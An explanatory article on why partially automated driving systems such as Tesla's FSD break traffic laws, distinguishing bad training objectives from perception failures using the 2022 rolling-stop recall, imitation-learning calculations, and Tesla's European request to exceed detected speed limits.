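# Telling Bad Objectives from Perception Failures in Learned Driving Systems

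## What happens between a car seeing a stop sign and braking for it?

Many cars can now steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for long stretches while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2. A prominent example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which handles city junctions and turns as well as highways. Such systems sometimes break traffic laws. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, opened an inquiry into FSD after reports of cars running red lights and entering lanes of oncoming traffic. The inquiry covers about 2.9 million cars, according to the document that opened it, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

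When a car drives through a stop sign, it may have missed the sign, or it may have detected the sign and rolled through because its makers built or trained it to drive that way. The two faults need different repairs but can look identical from the kerb. Telling them apart requires knowing what happens between the camera and the brakes.

### One approach, stage by stage

When a car approaches a junction with a stop sign at 30 mph, an older, modular driving system handles the task with separate programs, each passing its result to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) lists their jobs as sensing, mapping and localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control. Drivers can see several of these jobs in the feature described on Tesla's owner's manual page *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, which works with cruise control and with Autosteer, Tesla's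 lane-keeping function. The page describes how Tesla intends the car to behave, rather than its measured behaviour.

The car first senses its surroundings. Tesla's FSD uses eight cameras that together cover the full circle around the car, according to *Article 39*, Tesla's filing for approval of the system in Europe. Other makers add radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. At the same time, the software works out where the car is, often using a stored map. The map can include a stop sign long before any camera detects it, but it won't include one that a road crew put up that morning. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the driverless taxi operator Waymo, gives a temporary stop sign as an example of what the onboard computer must handle in real time.

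Perception turns the images into an estimate of what is around the car, such as a stop sign 60 metres ahead on the right. It can miss real objects or detect ones that aren't there. Tesla warns in its manual that the car may ignore a junction when a tree or a large vehicle blocks the camera's view, and that it may detect a sign inaccurately and slow down unexpectedly.

Perception includes both finding the sign and judging whether it applies to the car's lane or to a side road that joins at a shallow angle. Tesla's touchscreen displays the equivalent judgement for traffic lights. It shows a light in an adjacent lane as faded, and the car does not slow for it. If the software misjudges which lane a sign or light applies to, that is a perception failure, even if it located every sign and light precisely.

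Prediction forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds. At a stop sign, these forecasts matter more for deciding when the car may leave than for deciding whether it should stop.

The planner then picks a path and a speed for each point along it. In Tesla's feature, the touchscreen shows the plan as a red line where the car will stop. The manual also gives an unusually plain example of a preference written as a rule. The driver presses the accelerator to confirm that the car should continue through the junction, but the software ignores the press if the car hasn't yet stopped for a stop sign. Tesla writes that the car is "not designed to proceed through a stop sign without stopping".

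Control, the last stage, turns the plan into braking. From 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, a gentle deceleration of 2 m/s² stops the car in 13.4² ÷ (2 × 2), or about 45 metres, and just under seven seconds. If perception detects the sign only at 20 metres, the car must brake at about 4.5 m/s², which passengers will notice. The software repeats all the stages throughout the stop. Nebot and Berrio Perez put the cycle rate of recent FSD versions at about 36 per second, or some 240 cycles during the gentle stop, so a detection that drops out halfway could still change the outcome.

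### The same approach in an end-to-end network

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "end-to-end" for systems whose training optimises the entire mapping from inputs to a driving action or a planned path. The simplest designs have no perception or prediction step. In an example from *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), a network takes in a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command, and outputs an action.

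Such a network takes in pixels from a red octagon and outputs a lower speed, and no part of it has to output "stop sign". It computes the speed through a long chain of arithmetic whose intermediate numbers have no labels.

Tesla describes FSD in roughly these terms. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, gave the fullest public account in a conference talk, transcribed in CEO Interviews' *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). He said that a single large network takes in video and other sensor data and produces the next action, and that it no longer does explicit perception of things like vehicles and road boundaries. By his account, thirty seconds of input can amount to about two billion tokens (the small chunks such networks divide data into), which the network has to reduce to roughly two, the next steering and the next acceleration.

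The network may still encode the presence of a stop sign internally. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes a Waymo research design in which the network represents each object as a list of numbers and learns in training what those numbers encode. Some of them will probably distinguish a stop sign from a tree trunk, though no programmer assigned them that role. Developers can also train a network on side tasks, such as detecting objects, alongside the driving itself. Guan and colleagues distinguish side tasks that exist only during training from outputs that stay visible while the car drives. If the side tasks exist only during training, the finished system may output only a path, whereas visible outputs let an engineer check how the system interpreted the scene.

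Elluswamy said that Tesla's network can produce side outputs like these on request, including traffic signs, and that they help with debugging. He added that only the control actions ultimately matter in the car. So a correctly labelled stop sign in a side output is good evidence that the information reached the network, but much weaker evidence that it determined the braking.

In the CEO Interviews transcript, Elluswamy concedes that the modular approach, with stages a company could inspect, was much easier to debug. His main reason for giving it up is that human preferences are hard to write as code. For example, to drive round a puddle on a two-way road, a car has to enter the oncoming lane, which a planner should normally avoid, and he sees no good way to specify how to weigh a splash against that risk. He also says that the hand-over from perception to planning loses information. Similarly,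 Guan and colleagues say that developers may tune a perception module to score well on detection when detection scores are only weakly related to good planning. But they also warn that joint training makes failures harder to debug, and that a jointly trained network may rely on the car's own motion or its route and underuse what the cameras show.

Some designs fall in between. Waymo also trains its system end to end, but *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that still produces explicit objects, their meanings and the elements of the road layout. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed path, and Waymo said in 2026 that these checks cover traffic laws as well as physical limits. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the company says that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet its safety bar at the scale on which it operates.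 Waymo is not a neutral judge, because it competes with companies that describe their systems this way. Understanding AI suggests that the differences are smaller than either side admits, and that Tesla and the British developer Wayve may be playing down how modular their own systems are. Outsiders know about FSD's internals largely from Tesla's own talks and filings, so the claim that it is one undivided network should be treated as Tesla's description.

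### What the system prefers

The driving policy is the part of a driving system that turns what the car senses into a planned path and speed. In a modular system it is roughly the planner, but in an end-to-end network it is hard to say where perception stops and the policy starts.

The objective is what the system's makers built or trained it to prefer. In a modular planner, an engineer can often identify the objective because it consists of written rules and penalties, like Tesla's rule about the accelerator. A learned policy gets its objective from training, and there are two main ways to train such a policy.

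Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce recorded human driving. Each demonstration pairs what the sensors recorded with the path that the human then drove. In the simplest version, training adjusts the network so as to minimise the average, over all demonstrations, of

‖π(o) − h‖²

where o is the recorded input, π(o) is the path that the policy plans from it, and h is the path the human took. The formula has no term for stop signs and none for the law. What the policy comes to prefer at a stop sign depends on what the drivers in the data did at stop signs. Guan and colleagues find that imitation remains the dominant source of training signal in the field, and Tesla tells European regulators that its network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Somebody or something has to pick out the high-quality driving, and that choice is then part of the objective too.

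In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, often in a simulator, and collects rewards or penalties. Training shifts it towards actions that earn more in total. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common sequence in which developers use imitation learning to get a competent baseline, then reinforcement learning to improve on it. They expect the second phase to push the policy beyond the human-style biases it copied in the first. Whether that happens at stop signs depends on what is rewarded. They include legality among the outcomes worth rewarding. A policy rewarded only for smoothness and progress would have no reason to stop completely and some reason to keep rolling.

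### Bad objectives, perception failures and other causes

A bad objective is one that permits the violation even when the system has read the scene correctly. Suppose a planner charges one point for every second of delay and two points for crossing a stop line with the wheels still turning. A full stop takes three seconds longer than a slow roll. The roll therefore wins by a point, and it wins every time, with the sign in plain view and correctly assigned to the car's lane. (Tesla once built a rolling-stop function into FSD on purpose, and recalled it in 2022.)

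A perception failure is a missed, misread or wrongly assigned sign, signal or road user that leads to the wrong action. Suppose the same planner now has a penalty of a hundred points for rolling, instead of two, but a branch hides most of the sign. Perception doesn't detect the sign, so the planner has no stop line at which to apply the penalty, and the car drives through even though its objective was fine.

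Calling an objective bad requires stating the standard it is judged by. The planner above has a bad objective by the standard of a traffic law that requires a complete stop. Speed limits are a real and more contested case. In its European filing, Tesla asks for permission to let FSD exceed the speed limit it has detected, in certain cases, to drive at an appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic. That objective is bad by the standard of the posted limit, but Tesla judges it by the flow of traffic and calls it appropriate. By either standard, exceeding the limit in these cases is not a perception failure, because the car has read the sign.

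Some stop-sign violations have causes other than a bad objective or a perception failure. The map can omit a junction or put the stop line in the wrong place. The car can stop correctly but then pull out too soon because the software wrongly predicts that a crossing driver will wait. Faulty control can carry the car past the line where the plan had it stop. The driver can also override the system, most simply by pressing the accelerator.

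### What the driver's duty to supervise leaves open

Driver input was central to a fatal stop-sign crash in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019. George McGee's Tesla Model S ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her companion, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. McGee had bent down to look for his dropped phone. The case concerned Autopilot, a Tesla driver-assistance system that needs constant oversight. Jurors found Tesla 33% responsible, and a judge later upheld the award of about $243 million, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla blames the driver alone, partly because his foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot, according to Straight Arrow News' *Jury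 finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*. The company has asked an appeals court to throw out the verdict, according to Curley (2026) in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

The 33% is a share of responsibility, so it does not show whether the software detected the stop sign or how it would have responded to the sign if McGee had kept his foot off the pedal.

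Likewise, we can't tell from a system's Level 2 label why it made an error. The levels are defined in J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the driver is responsible for detecting objects and events and responding to them. The system may also detect a great deal, but the driver may not rely on it. Tesla, quoting the standard, stresses that a level expresses the design intention for a feature and does not rank its technical sophistication. A maker could put the same network into a car with a supervising driver or into one without, and the level would change but the reasons for any given error would not.

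In the document that opened its FSD inquiry, NHTSA says the driver of a Level 2 car remains fully responsible for obeying traffic laws, but it treats the system's behavior as a separate question. The agency wants to know whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that a driver has no real chance to step in. It also plans to assess whether FSD can detect traffic signals, display them to the driver and respond to them appropriately. The red-light complaints it had already collected included reports of cars that failed to stop fully and cars that failed to detect or display the right signal.

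## How does a driving system come to roll through stop signs?

A driving system can roll through stop signs because its maker programmed it to, or because its network learned the habit from recordings of people who do. Tesla documented the first route in a recall filing. The evidence for the second is weaker, consisting of a livestreamed drive, some remarks by Tesla's executives and a calculation. But the second route probably matters more for the systems on the road now.

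### A rolling stop that Tesla wrote on purpose

On 20 October 2020 Tesla sent a software update to the limited group of customers who were testing FSD, then called FSD Beta. The update contained a function named "rolling stop". It let the car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second, a jogging pace) without coming to rest first. Tesla's recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), covers 53,822 cars and lists seven conditions for the function to act:

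1. The driver had enabled it in the FSD Beta profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. The software detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near it.
6. The car had sufficient visibility on the approach.
7. Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

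If any of the seven failed, the function stayed off and the car was meant to stop completely.

The second condition shows that the recall describes intended behaviour, not a failure to see the signs. The function could act only after the software had recognised the junction as an all-way stop, whether from the cameras, a stored map or both. A car that had missed the signs would have had no reason to slow to 5.6 mph. Rolling through by Tesla's rules also required more perception than a full stop, because the car had to find the sign and the place to stop and then establish that nobody was coming and that it could see far enough to know. The objective was bad by the standard of the law, which requires a complete stop.

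A perception failure could still have made things worse. If the software had missed a cyclist, it would have wrongly treated the fifth condition as met, and the car would have rolled through the stop sign when Tesla's own rule required a stop.

Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function and its operating limits, and on 20 January, fifteen months after the release, it decided on a recall. The remedy was another software update, version 2021.44.30.15, which disabled the function. Tesla expected to start sending out the update in early February. Later FSD Beta releases would also omit the function, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function. It estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect, which makes sense because the defect was a design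 decision, not a broken part. But a car with the function installed did not necessarily roll through stop signs. Consumer Reports' *Tesla Recalls 'Full Self-Driving' Because Vehicles Can Roll Through Stop Signs* describes cars that owners could configure to do so, and the first condition supports this.

Some customers missed the function. In interviews with Tesla users for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), one said the full stops made the drive "less natural". Another reported using the Beta less and said that at a clear junction "almost everyone does rolling stops". Complaints like these give a maker a commercial reason to bring the behaviour back. Tesla's executives later made the second user's claim about human drivers themselves.

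### The version 12 drive

On 25 August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, livestreamed a 45-minute drive through Palo Alto, with Elluswamy beside him, in a Model S running an unreleased version 12 of FSD. Musk said the hand-written driving rules were gone. Version 11 had contained over 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had "basically none of that", he said, according to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023). He also said that no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign. When the car passed a cyclist, he remarked that it was "just doing what people do", according to *Elon Musk Shows Tesla FSD Beta V12 Live Test Drive on X*, an article on the Tesla fan site Tesmanian.

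At one junction the car slowed at a stop sign but drove over the painted stop line without halting. Elluswamy said only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs, citing data Tesla had analysed. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it.

The roll happened about eighteen months after Tesla began removing the rolling-stop function. If Musk's description of the software is right, no programmer had put the behaviour back, and the obvious source is the human driving in the training videos. His remark about regulators supports this, because Tesla would hardly need to train full stops separately if ordinary recordings already taught them. But both points depend on the company's own account, and the roll is a single event in a pixelated video stream. The slowing suggests that the network had detected something about the junction, which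 could have been the sign, the painted line or just the look of a crossroads.

About twenty minutes into the drive, Musk had to take over at a traffic light. Vice's *Elon Musk Stops Self-Driving Tesla From Lurching Into Intersection In Demo* describes how the car, which was supposed to go straight, lurched forward when the left-turn light went green, even though the light for going straight was still red. It looks more like the car matched a signal to the wrong lane than like it copied a habit, since people don't routinely set off on red when the arrow beside them changes. Musk's remedy was to feed the network more video of traffic lights. That may well fix a misassigned light, but more video of ordinary drivers would give the network more examples of rolling stops, unless someone chose the clips carefully.

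### How often do people stop?

Elluswamy's figure comes in two versions. In Kothari's account, 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. In Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk first says that barely 5% of drivers slow all the way to zero, and his companion corrects him, saying that just 0.5% do so at *all* stop signs. The second version counts only drivers who never roll, so it is compatible with a great many full stops. If every driver stopped fully 21% of the time, at random, 0.9% of them would stop fully at three signs in a row and 0.2% at four in a row. Both men also used the figure to illustrate how regulation affects the software, so they had some reason to prefer a low one.

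Researchers who observe drivers have found a much higher rate of full stops than 0.5%. *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (Barnwal, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) used four weeks of recordings from cameras and sensors fitted to the cars of 32 drivers around Omaha, Nebraska. Human reviewers classified the video of each approach to a stop sign. On 1,660 approaches where no other road user affected the driver's speed, they counted 347 full stops (21%), 1,036 rolling stops (62%) and 277 cases (17%) in which the driver went through without slowing down. The drivers were not a random sample, because the project studied diabetes and 18 of the 32 had it.

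Measured compliance also depends on how a full stop is defined. Barnwal and colleagues counted a full stop only if the car stood still for at least two seconds. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a blog page that lists older research, criticizes a 1986 Canadian study for using the same two-second rule, which it says is stricter than the law. A stricter definition should lower measured compliance, yet the Omaha figure is still some forty times Elluswamy's. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that Tesla's count relied on wheel-speed data, which would register a creep of half a mile per hour that a person watching video would count as a stop. Another study, *Strategy and safety at stop intersections in older adults*, codes a pass as a full stop at approximately zero, a rolling stop below 5 mph, and a "no-stop" above that. On that scale, a Tesla moving at the recalled function's top speed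 of 5.6 mph would be coded as a "no-stop".

The same blog page quotes a 1988 study by McKelvie and Schamer in which compliance fell to 15% when no other vehicles were around. But Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study* reports that nearly half the drivers at its stop signs in the summer of 2026 treated them as yield signs, so roughly half stopped. Bicycle Colorado is an advocacy group, its partner Obvio.AI works in camera enforcement, and they picked places where communities had raised safety concerns. All of this should push the violation rate up, which makes the 50% who stopped harder to reconcile with the idea that almost nobody stops.

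The 0.5% figure is probably wrong as a share of individual stops, but the broader claim that most people roll through stop signs when the road is clear is well supported.

### What a network learns from drivers who roll

Engineers call the simplest kind of imitation learning behavioural cloning. Its loss is the average squared gap between what the policy plans and what the human did. For N demonstrations and a network with internal numbers θ, that is

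L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(oᵢ) − hᵢ‖²

where oᵢ and hᵢ are the recorded input and the human's driving in the i-th demonstration. In another common version, the network outputs a probability for each possible action, and training minimises

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(hᵢ | oᵢ)

which penalises the network for giving a low probability to what the human did. At a stop sign the two versions go wrong in different ways.

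Take 1,000 demonstrations of stop signs that look the same to the network, and use Elluswamy's figure as a share of passes. Five drivers stop fully. Suppose the other 995 pass at 5 mph. In the probability version, the loss is lowest when the policy gives a full stop a probability of 5 in 1,000, so it stops fully 0.5% of the time and rolls the rest. In the squared-error version, the policy must pick a single speed v that minimises

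5v² + 995(v − 5)²

and the answer is the average, 4.975 mph. This policy never stops at all. It has fitted the data as well as any single speed can, and an engineer who looked only at the training loss would see nothing wrong.

One repair is to give the rare full stops more weight in the loss. If each counts w times as much as a roll, they make up 95% of the weighted data when

5w ÷ (5w + 995) = 0.95

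which gives w = 3,781. The probability version would then stop fully 95% of the time. The squared-error version would predict 0.25 mph, which is much slower but still rolling, because an average reaches zero only when the rolls have no weight left.

The numbers change a good deal with other estimates of human behaviour. The table is still based on the assumption that everyone who doesn't stop passes at 5 mph, which is too low for the Omaha drivers who did not slow down at all.

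| Full stops in the data | Basis | Speed predicted by squared error | Weight per full stop needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Elluswamy's figure, read as a share of passes | 4.98 mph | 3,781 |
| 15% | McKelvie and Schamer, no other vehicles | 4.25 mph | 108 |
| 21% | Barnwal and colleagues, no interfering traffic | 3.95 mph | 72 |
| 38% | Barnwal and colleagues, all approaches | 3.10 mph | 31 |
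| about 50% | Bicycle Colorado | 2.50 mph | 19 |

Even if Elluswamy's figure were wrong by a factor of forty, or even a hundred, a policy that copied people without correction would still roll through stop signs. The size of the error would only affect how hard the repair is. A weight of 19 is unremarkable, but with a weight of 3,781, five recordings dominate what the network learns about stop signs, so it also learns whatever was peculiar to those five junctions.

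How drivers' behavior varies with the scene matters more than the averages. Across all 3,004 approaches that Barnwal and colleagues classified, drivers came to a full stop 60% of the time when a crossing vehicle was present and 20% of the time when none was. A network that takes in the whole scene can learn that difference, and would then tend to stop when another vehicle is crossing and roll through when the junction is clear. This is close to what Tesla's fourth condition specified in code, so imitation can produce something like the recalled function without any programmer choosing it.

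### How a maker can shift the habit

A company that trains a system on human driving still chooses which recordings to use. Kothari reports that during the version 12 drive, Musk stressed the need for good recordings and said that adding many mediocre ones would not make the car drive better. For stop signs, the simplest policy is to keep the clips with full stops and discard the rest. Collecting 10,000 such clips would take two million recorded passes at Elluswamy's rate, but fewer than 50,000 at the Omaha rate for clear junctions.

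Selecting full stops also selects many junctions with cross traffic. In the Omaha data, a crossing vehicle had affected the driver's speed in 60% of the full stops. A network trained on such a selection could therefore learn to stop for the other car instead of the sign, which is an instance of causal confusion.

Another way to address the shortage of demonstrations is to create them artificially. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did this for two publicly available driving models, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They rebuilt real junctions in 3D from recorded drives and added stop signs and stop lines where usable ones were missing. A rule-based driver then aimed to stop half a metre before the line and waited two seconds if nobody was crossing. The researchers trained the models on the resulting images and paths,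 mixed with the original driving data.

After four rounds, AutoVLA stopped before the line in 89.7% of cases, up from 10.0%, and ReCogDrive rose from zero to 66.7%. In control scenes, where the sign applied to the cross street and the car should have kept going, AutoVLA's rate of unnecessary braking fell from 6.4% to 3.6% and ReCogDrive's stayed at zero, so the models had not simply learned to brake more everywhere. However, ReCogDrive barely improved at yielding to cross traffic, which is the purpose of stopping (58.8% before, 59.2% after).

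The experiment is good evidence that demonstrations can teach a model the habit of stopping, but poor evidence about why the model rolled through stop signs. The researchers constructed the scenes, and a model might fail in an unfamiliar scene because it never learned to use the sign, without having copied a rolling stop from anyone.

Heavy-handed correction can also make a car brake when it doesn't need to. Luo and colleagues tested this in a parallel task, where cars had to avoid a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. When they left out the matching clips in which no pedestrian appeared, ReCogDrive's collision-free rate rose from 75.1% to 94.4%. But the model braked indiscriminately, and its progress through the harmless scenes fell from 67% of the expert's to 22%. A developer who weighted full stops very heavily, without including examples of when to keep going, could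 expect similar unnecessary braking at junctions where the stop sign faces another road.

People's choices also enter through labels, which workers add to recorded video so that a network can learn from it. Tesla told some of these labellers to ignore signs that ban U-turns or right turns on red, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*. The article retells a Business Insider report based on interviews with 17 current and former employees. The stated aim of the instructions was a system that would "drive like a human, not a robot that's just following the rules". Quartz quotes a passage from the same report in which seven workers describe a relaxed attitude to road rules. Futurism quotes an essay dictated to Business Insider, in which an unnamed worker at Tesla's Buffalo site said that such instructions made colleagues uncomfortable. All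 three accounts rely on Business Insider, so they don't corroborate each other much. They concern turn restrictions, and none of the quoted workers mentions stop signs.

The allegation is still relevant because it makes the two kinds of fault harder to tell apart. If labellers skip a type of sign, a network trained on their labels may never learn to detect it. An engineer who inspected the network's output would find no sign and might conclude that perception had failed, when someone had decided that the sign should not be labelled. It is unclear from the workers' remarks whether the labels trained a detector, a planner or both. Priorities can have a similar effect without any instruction about signs. In 2026 Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla labellers, and according to The Next Web (2026), engineers and managers treated speeding as a low-priority issue.

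Rewards can change the rolling habit more than clips and labels do, but how much depends on the starting policy. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the maker rewards an imitation-trained policy for good outcomes and penalizes it for departing from the behavior it copied. If β sets the size of that penalty, the best policy multiplies the copied probability of each action by exp(reward ÷ β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the copied policy makes a full stop 0.5% of the time, reaching 95% means raising the odds of a full stop by a factor of 3,781, so the reward for a full stop must exceed the reward for a roll by about 8.2β. If the difference is only 3β, the policy stops fully about 9% of the time. A maker could therefore reward full stops, see their rate rise nearly twentyfold, and still ship a car that usually rolls through stop signs. Tesla uses reinforcement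 learning on FSD, but how its rewards treat stop signs is not public.

Finally, the driver's choice of setting may affect how the car stops. The recalled function depended on a profile setting, and FSD Beta offered profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. In a learned system, a simple way to build such profiles is to give the network the profile as an extra input and train each profile on clips of suitable drivers. Suppose the data contain 1,000 passes through stop signs, 500 by calm drivers who made 180 full stops and 500 by brisk drivers who made 20. A policy that matches the data will stop fully 36% of the time on the calm setting and 4% on the brisk one. The camera images, and whatever the network extracts from them about the sign, can be identical in both cases. Tesla may build its profiles differently, but any profile that changes how the car stops changes the objective.

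### What FSD does at stop signs now

After the 2022 recall, the evidence became patchy. One FSD tester, who posts on YouTube as Detroit Tesla, got a ticket for rolling through a stop sign, according to InsideEVs. He took the car back to the same spot to reproduce the behaviour, and it stopped completely every time. He said he had not saved footage of the incident, so nobody can check what happened.

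In October 2025 Tesla reintroduced an aggressive driving profile called Mad Max with FSD version 14.1.2. In the release notes, Tesla promised higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than the next profile down, and wrote that the chosen profile now had "a stronger impact on behavior". Within a day, people had posted videos of cars in this mode driving more than 15 mph over the limit and rolling through stop signs, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025). The passages EVXL quotes from the notes don't mention stop signs. If the profile did cause the cars to roll through them, Tesla may have intended this, or it may have been a side effect of making the cars drive more assertively.

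Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* argues that because Tesla's cameras can read stop signs, FSD must be breaking the law deliberately. That may be true, but the argument doesn't establish it, because a camera system that reads nearly all stop signs can still miss the one in the video. Better evidence would be the same car rolling through the same sign in Mad Max mode and stopping at it in a calmer profile.

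The only description of ordinary behaviour in 2026 comes from a weak source, an accessory seller's blog post published in August. Basenor's *FSD vs. Rolling Stops* claims that current FSD stops completely and sometimes stops twice, first at the line and again after creeping forward to see the crossing road. That would fit with Tesla having trained the system to make full stops, as Musk said in 2023, but also with a hand-written rule that Tesla has not mentioned. Neither the blog post nor the reports on Mad Max give a rate, such as full stops per hundred signs for each profile, and an owner's video of a single stop can't establish one.

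Meanwhile, the software keeps changing. Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7* (2026), a copy of release notes from August, lists another speed profile for customising driving style. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), which copies the notes for FSD version 14.3.4, lists upgrades to both the reinforcement learning stage and the vision encoder (the part of the network that first processes the camera images), the latter described as "expanding traffic sign understanding". If cars began to stop more reliably after that June update, either upgrade could be the cause.

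## When is driving as people do a bad objective?

Many human drivers speed and roll through stop signs. Whether copying them is a fault in a car depends on the standard, and at least four are in use: traffic law, crash risk, what other road users expect, and what the maker intended. A car that runs a red light into cross traffic fails all four, but rolling stops and keeping up with fast traffic meet some and fail others.

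### Four standards

Traffic law is the simplest standard to apply. A car must come to a complete stop at a stop sign, and a car doing 60 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit is speeding, however fast everyone else is going.

Crash risk depends much more on the scene. A roll at 5 mph through an empty junction with long sight lines adds little danger, while the same roll past a tall hedge could kill a cyclist, yet the law treats the two alike.

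Other road users plan around what they think a car will do. Most drivers in the Omaha recordings rolled through when the road was clear, so a driver may be surprised when the car ahead stops fully. A pedestrian about to step off the kerb expects the car to stop. Both expectations are reasonable, and they can conflict at the same junction.

The maker's intention can change while everything else stays the same. In 2021, a Tesla with the rolling-stop function switched on behaved as designed when it rolled through an empty all-way stop. After recall 22V-037, the same roll went against Tesla's stated design, and the company's fixed-route tests in Europe call for complete stops.

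| Standard | Rolling stop at a clear junction | Keeping up with traffic above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic law | Violation | Violation |
| Crash risk | Small increase if the junction really is clear | Longer stopping distance and harder impacts, but perhaps fewer conflicts with faster cars |
| Other road users' expectations | Drivers behind may expect it, people crossing do not | Drivers behind expect it, people crossing may misjudge the gap |
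| Maker's intention | Tesla intended it until the 2022 recall | Tesla asked European regulators to permit it |

The maker's intention is very useful for diagnosing the behaviour, though it is a poor guide to whether the behaviour is acceptable. If a maker has said in writing that its cars will do something, we can explain why they do it without assuming they missed a sign.

"Driving as people do" also doesn't specify which people to imitate. For Europe, Tesla's trained operators have driven nearly two million miles by hand to produce what the company calls "Golden Manual" data. How those operators treat speed limits becomes part of what the network learns to prefer.

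### Tesla's request to exceed the detected limit

In Europe, a manufacturer needs approval before it can put a system like Tesla's FSD on the road. FSD does not fully comply with the relevant standard, UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance. EU law lets manufacturers apply for exemptions for new technology if they can show at least equivalent safety. Tesla asked for five, and Exemption Request 5 would let FSD exceed the detected speed limit to suit surrounding traffic.

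Tesla calls the function "vision max speed" in its filing. It appears to be the feature described as Contextual Max Speed in a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2026). The software decides how far the car may exceed the limit under this function, whereas a second feature, Speed Offset, lets the driver set that margin.

Exceeding a detected limit is a choice, because the software sets its maximum speed above the limit it detected, but the detected limit can be wrong. Suppose the true limit is 80 km/h and the software has picked up a 50 sign from a side road. A car that follows traffic at 75 exceeds the detected limit by 25 but is still driving legally. On another road, the software correctly detects a limit of 50, traffic is doing 65, and the car does 63. The software made the same kind of choice on both roads, but it made up for a perception failure on the first and broke the speed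 limit on the second.

Tesla's evidence for the request is Study 8, an analysis of 708 driving samples that the company says it selected at random from its European engineering fleet. Each sample had to meet five criteria:

1. The car was driving in Europe.
2. It had detected at least one other vehicle, ahead or behind, travelling in the same direction.
3. Vision max speed had raised the car's maximum above the limit that the system had determined.
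4. The car was on a controlled-access road or a city street.
5. Its actual speed was above that limit.

Tesla compared the car's speed with the median speed of the surrounding vehicles and with the speed of the fastest one. It excluded 28 samples in which either the car or the median traffic was moving at less than 25 km/h, which left 680. In 668 of these (98%), the car drove at or below the median speed. In the other 12, it slightly exceeded the median but not the speed of the fastest vehicle. Elsewhere in the filing, Tesla says the car did not exceed the fastest vehicle's speed in 99.9% of cases. If that figure isn't cautious rounding, the exception must be among the 28 excluded samples, because the car was faster than the fastest vehicle in none of the other 680.

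The study is decent evidence for the narrow claim that the function seldom makes the car faster than the vehicles around it. The result is a little stronger than matching traffic would require, since a car with a speed drawn at random from the traffic would exceed the median about half the time. But some of this is unavoidable, because on a single-lane road a car can't stay faster than the vehicle in front for long. Also, where the software had detected only one other vehicle, the median and fastest speeds were the same.

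Tesla concludes that vision max speed "corrects for incorrect speed limit determination". The comparison doesn't establish this, because none of the five criteria concerns the true limit. The 75 on an 80 road and the 63 on a 50 road would both count as successes. To support the conclusion, Tesla would have to look up the posted limit for each sample and count how often the detected one was wrong. A count of 600 out of the 680 would mean that the function mostly corrects misreadings, while a count of 60 would mean that it mostly makes the car speed.

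The criteria also exclude empty roads, so the study doesn't cover what the function does with no traffic to follow. It can't be used to estimate how often FSD exceeds the limit, because every sample is a case in which it did. The study has no crash outcomes, so Tesla relies on its general safety case for those. In that safety case, cars on FSD had 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than Teslas that people drove manually with active safety features. That comparison covers all FSD driving in North America, at legal and illegal speeds, with a human ready to step in. Tesla cautions that its fleet figures don't control for traffic density, weather or time of day, and that they should not be read as causal.

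### What the regulators decided

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted FSD a provisional approval on 10 April 2026, valid in the Netherlands. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, lists contextual speed among the approved system's departures from current rules, so RDW evidently accepted the substance of Request 5. Traficom describes the function more narrowly than Tesla's request does, saying that the car adapts to other traffic when the speed limit it has detected is uncertain or inaccurate.

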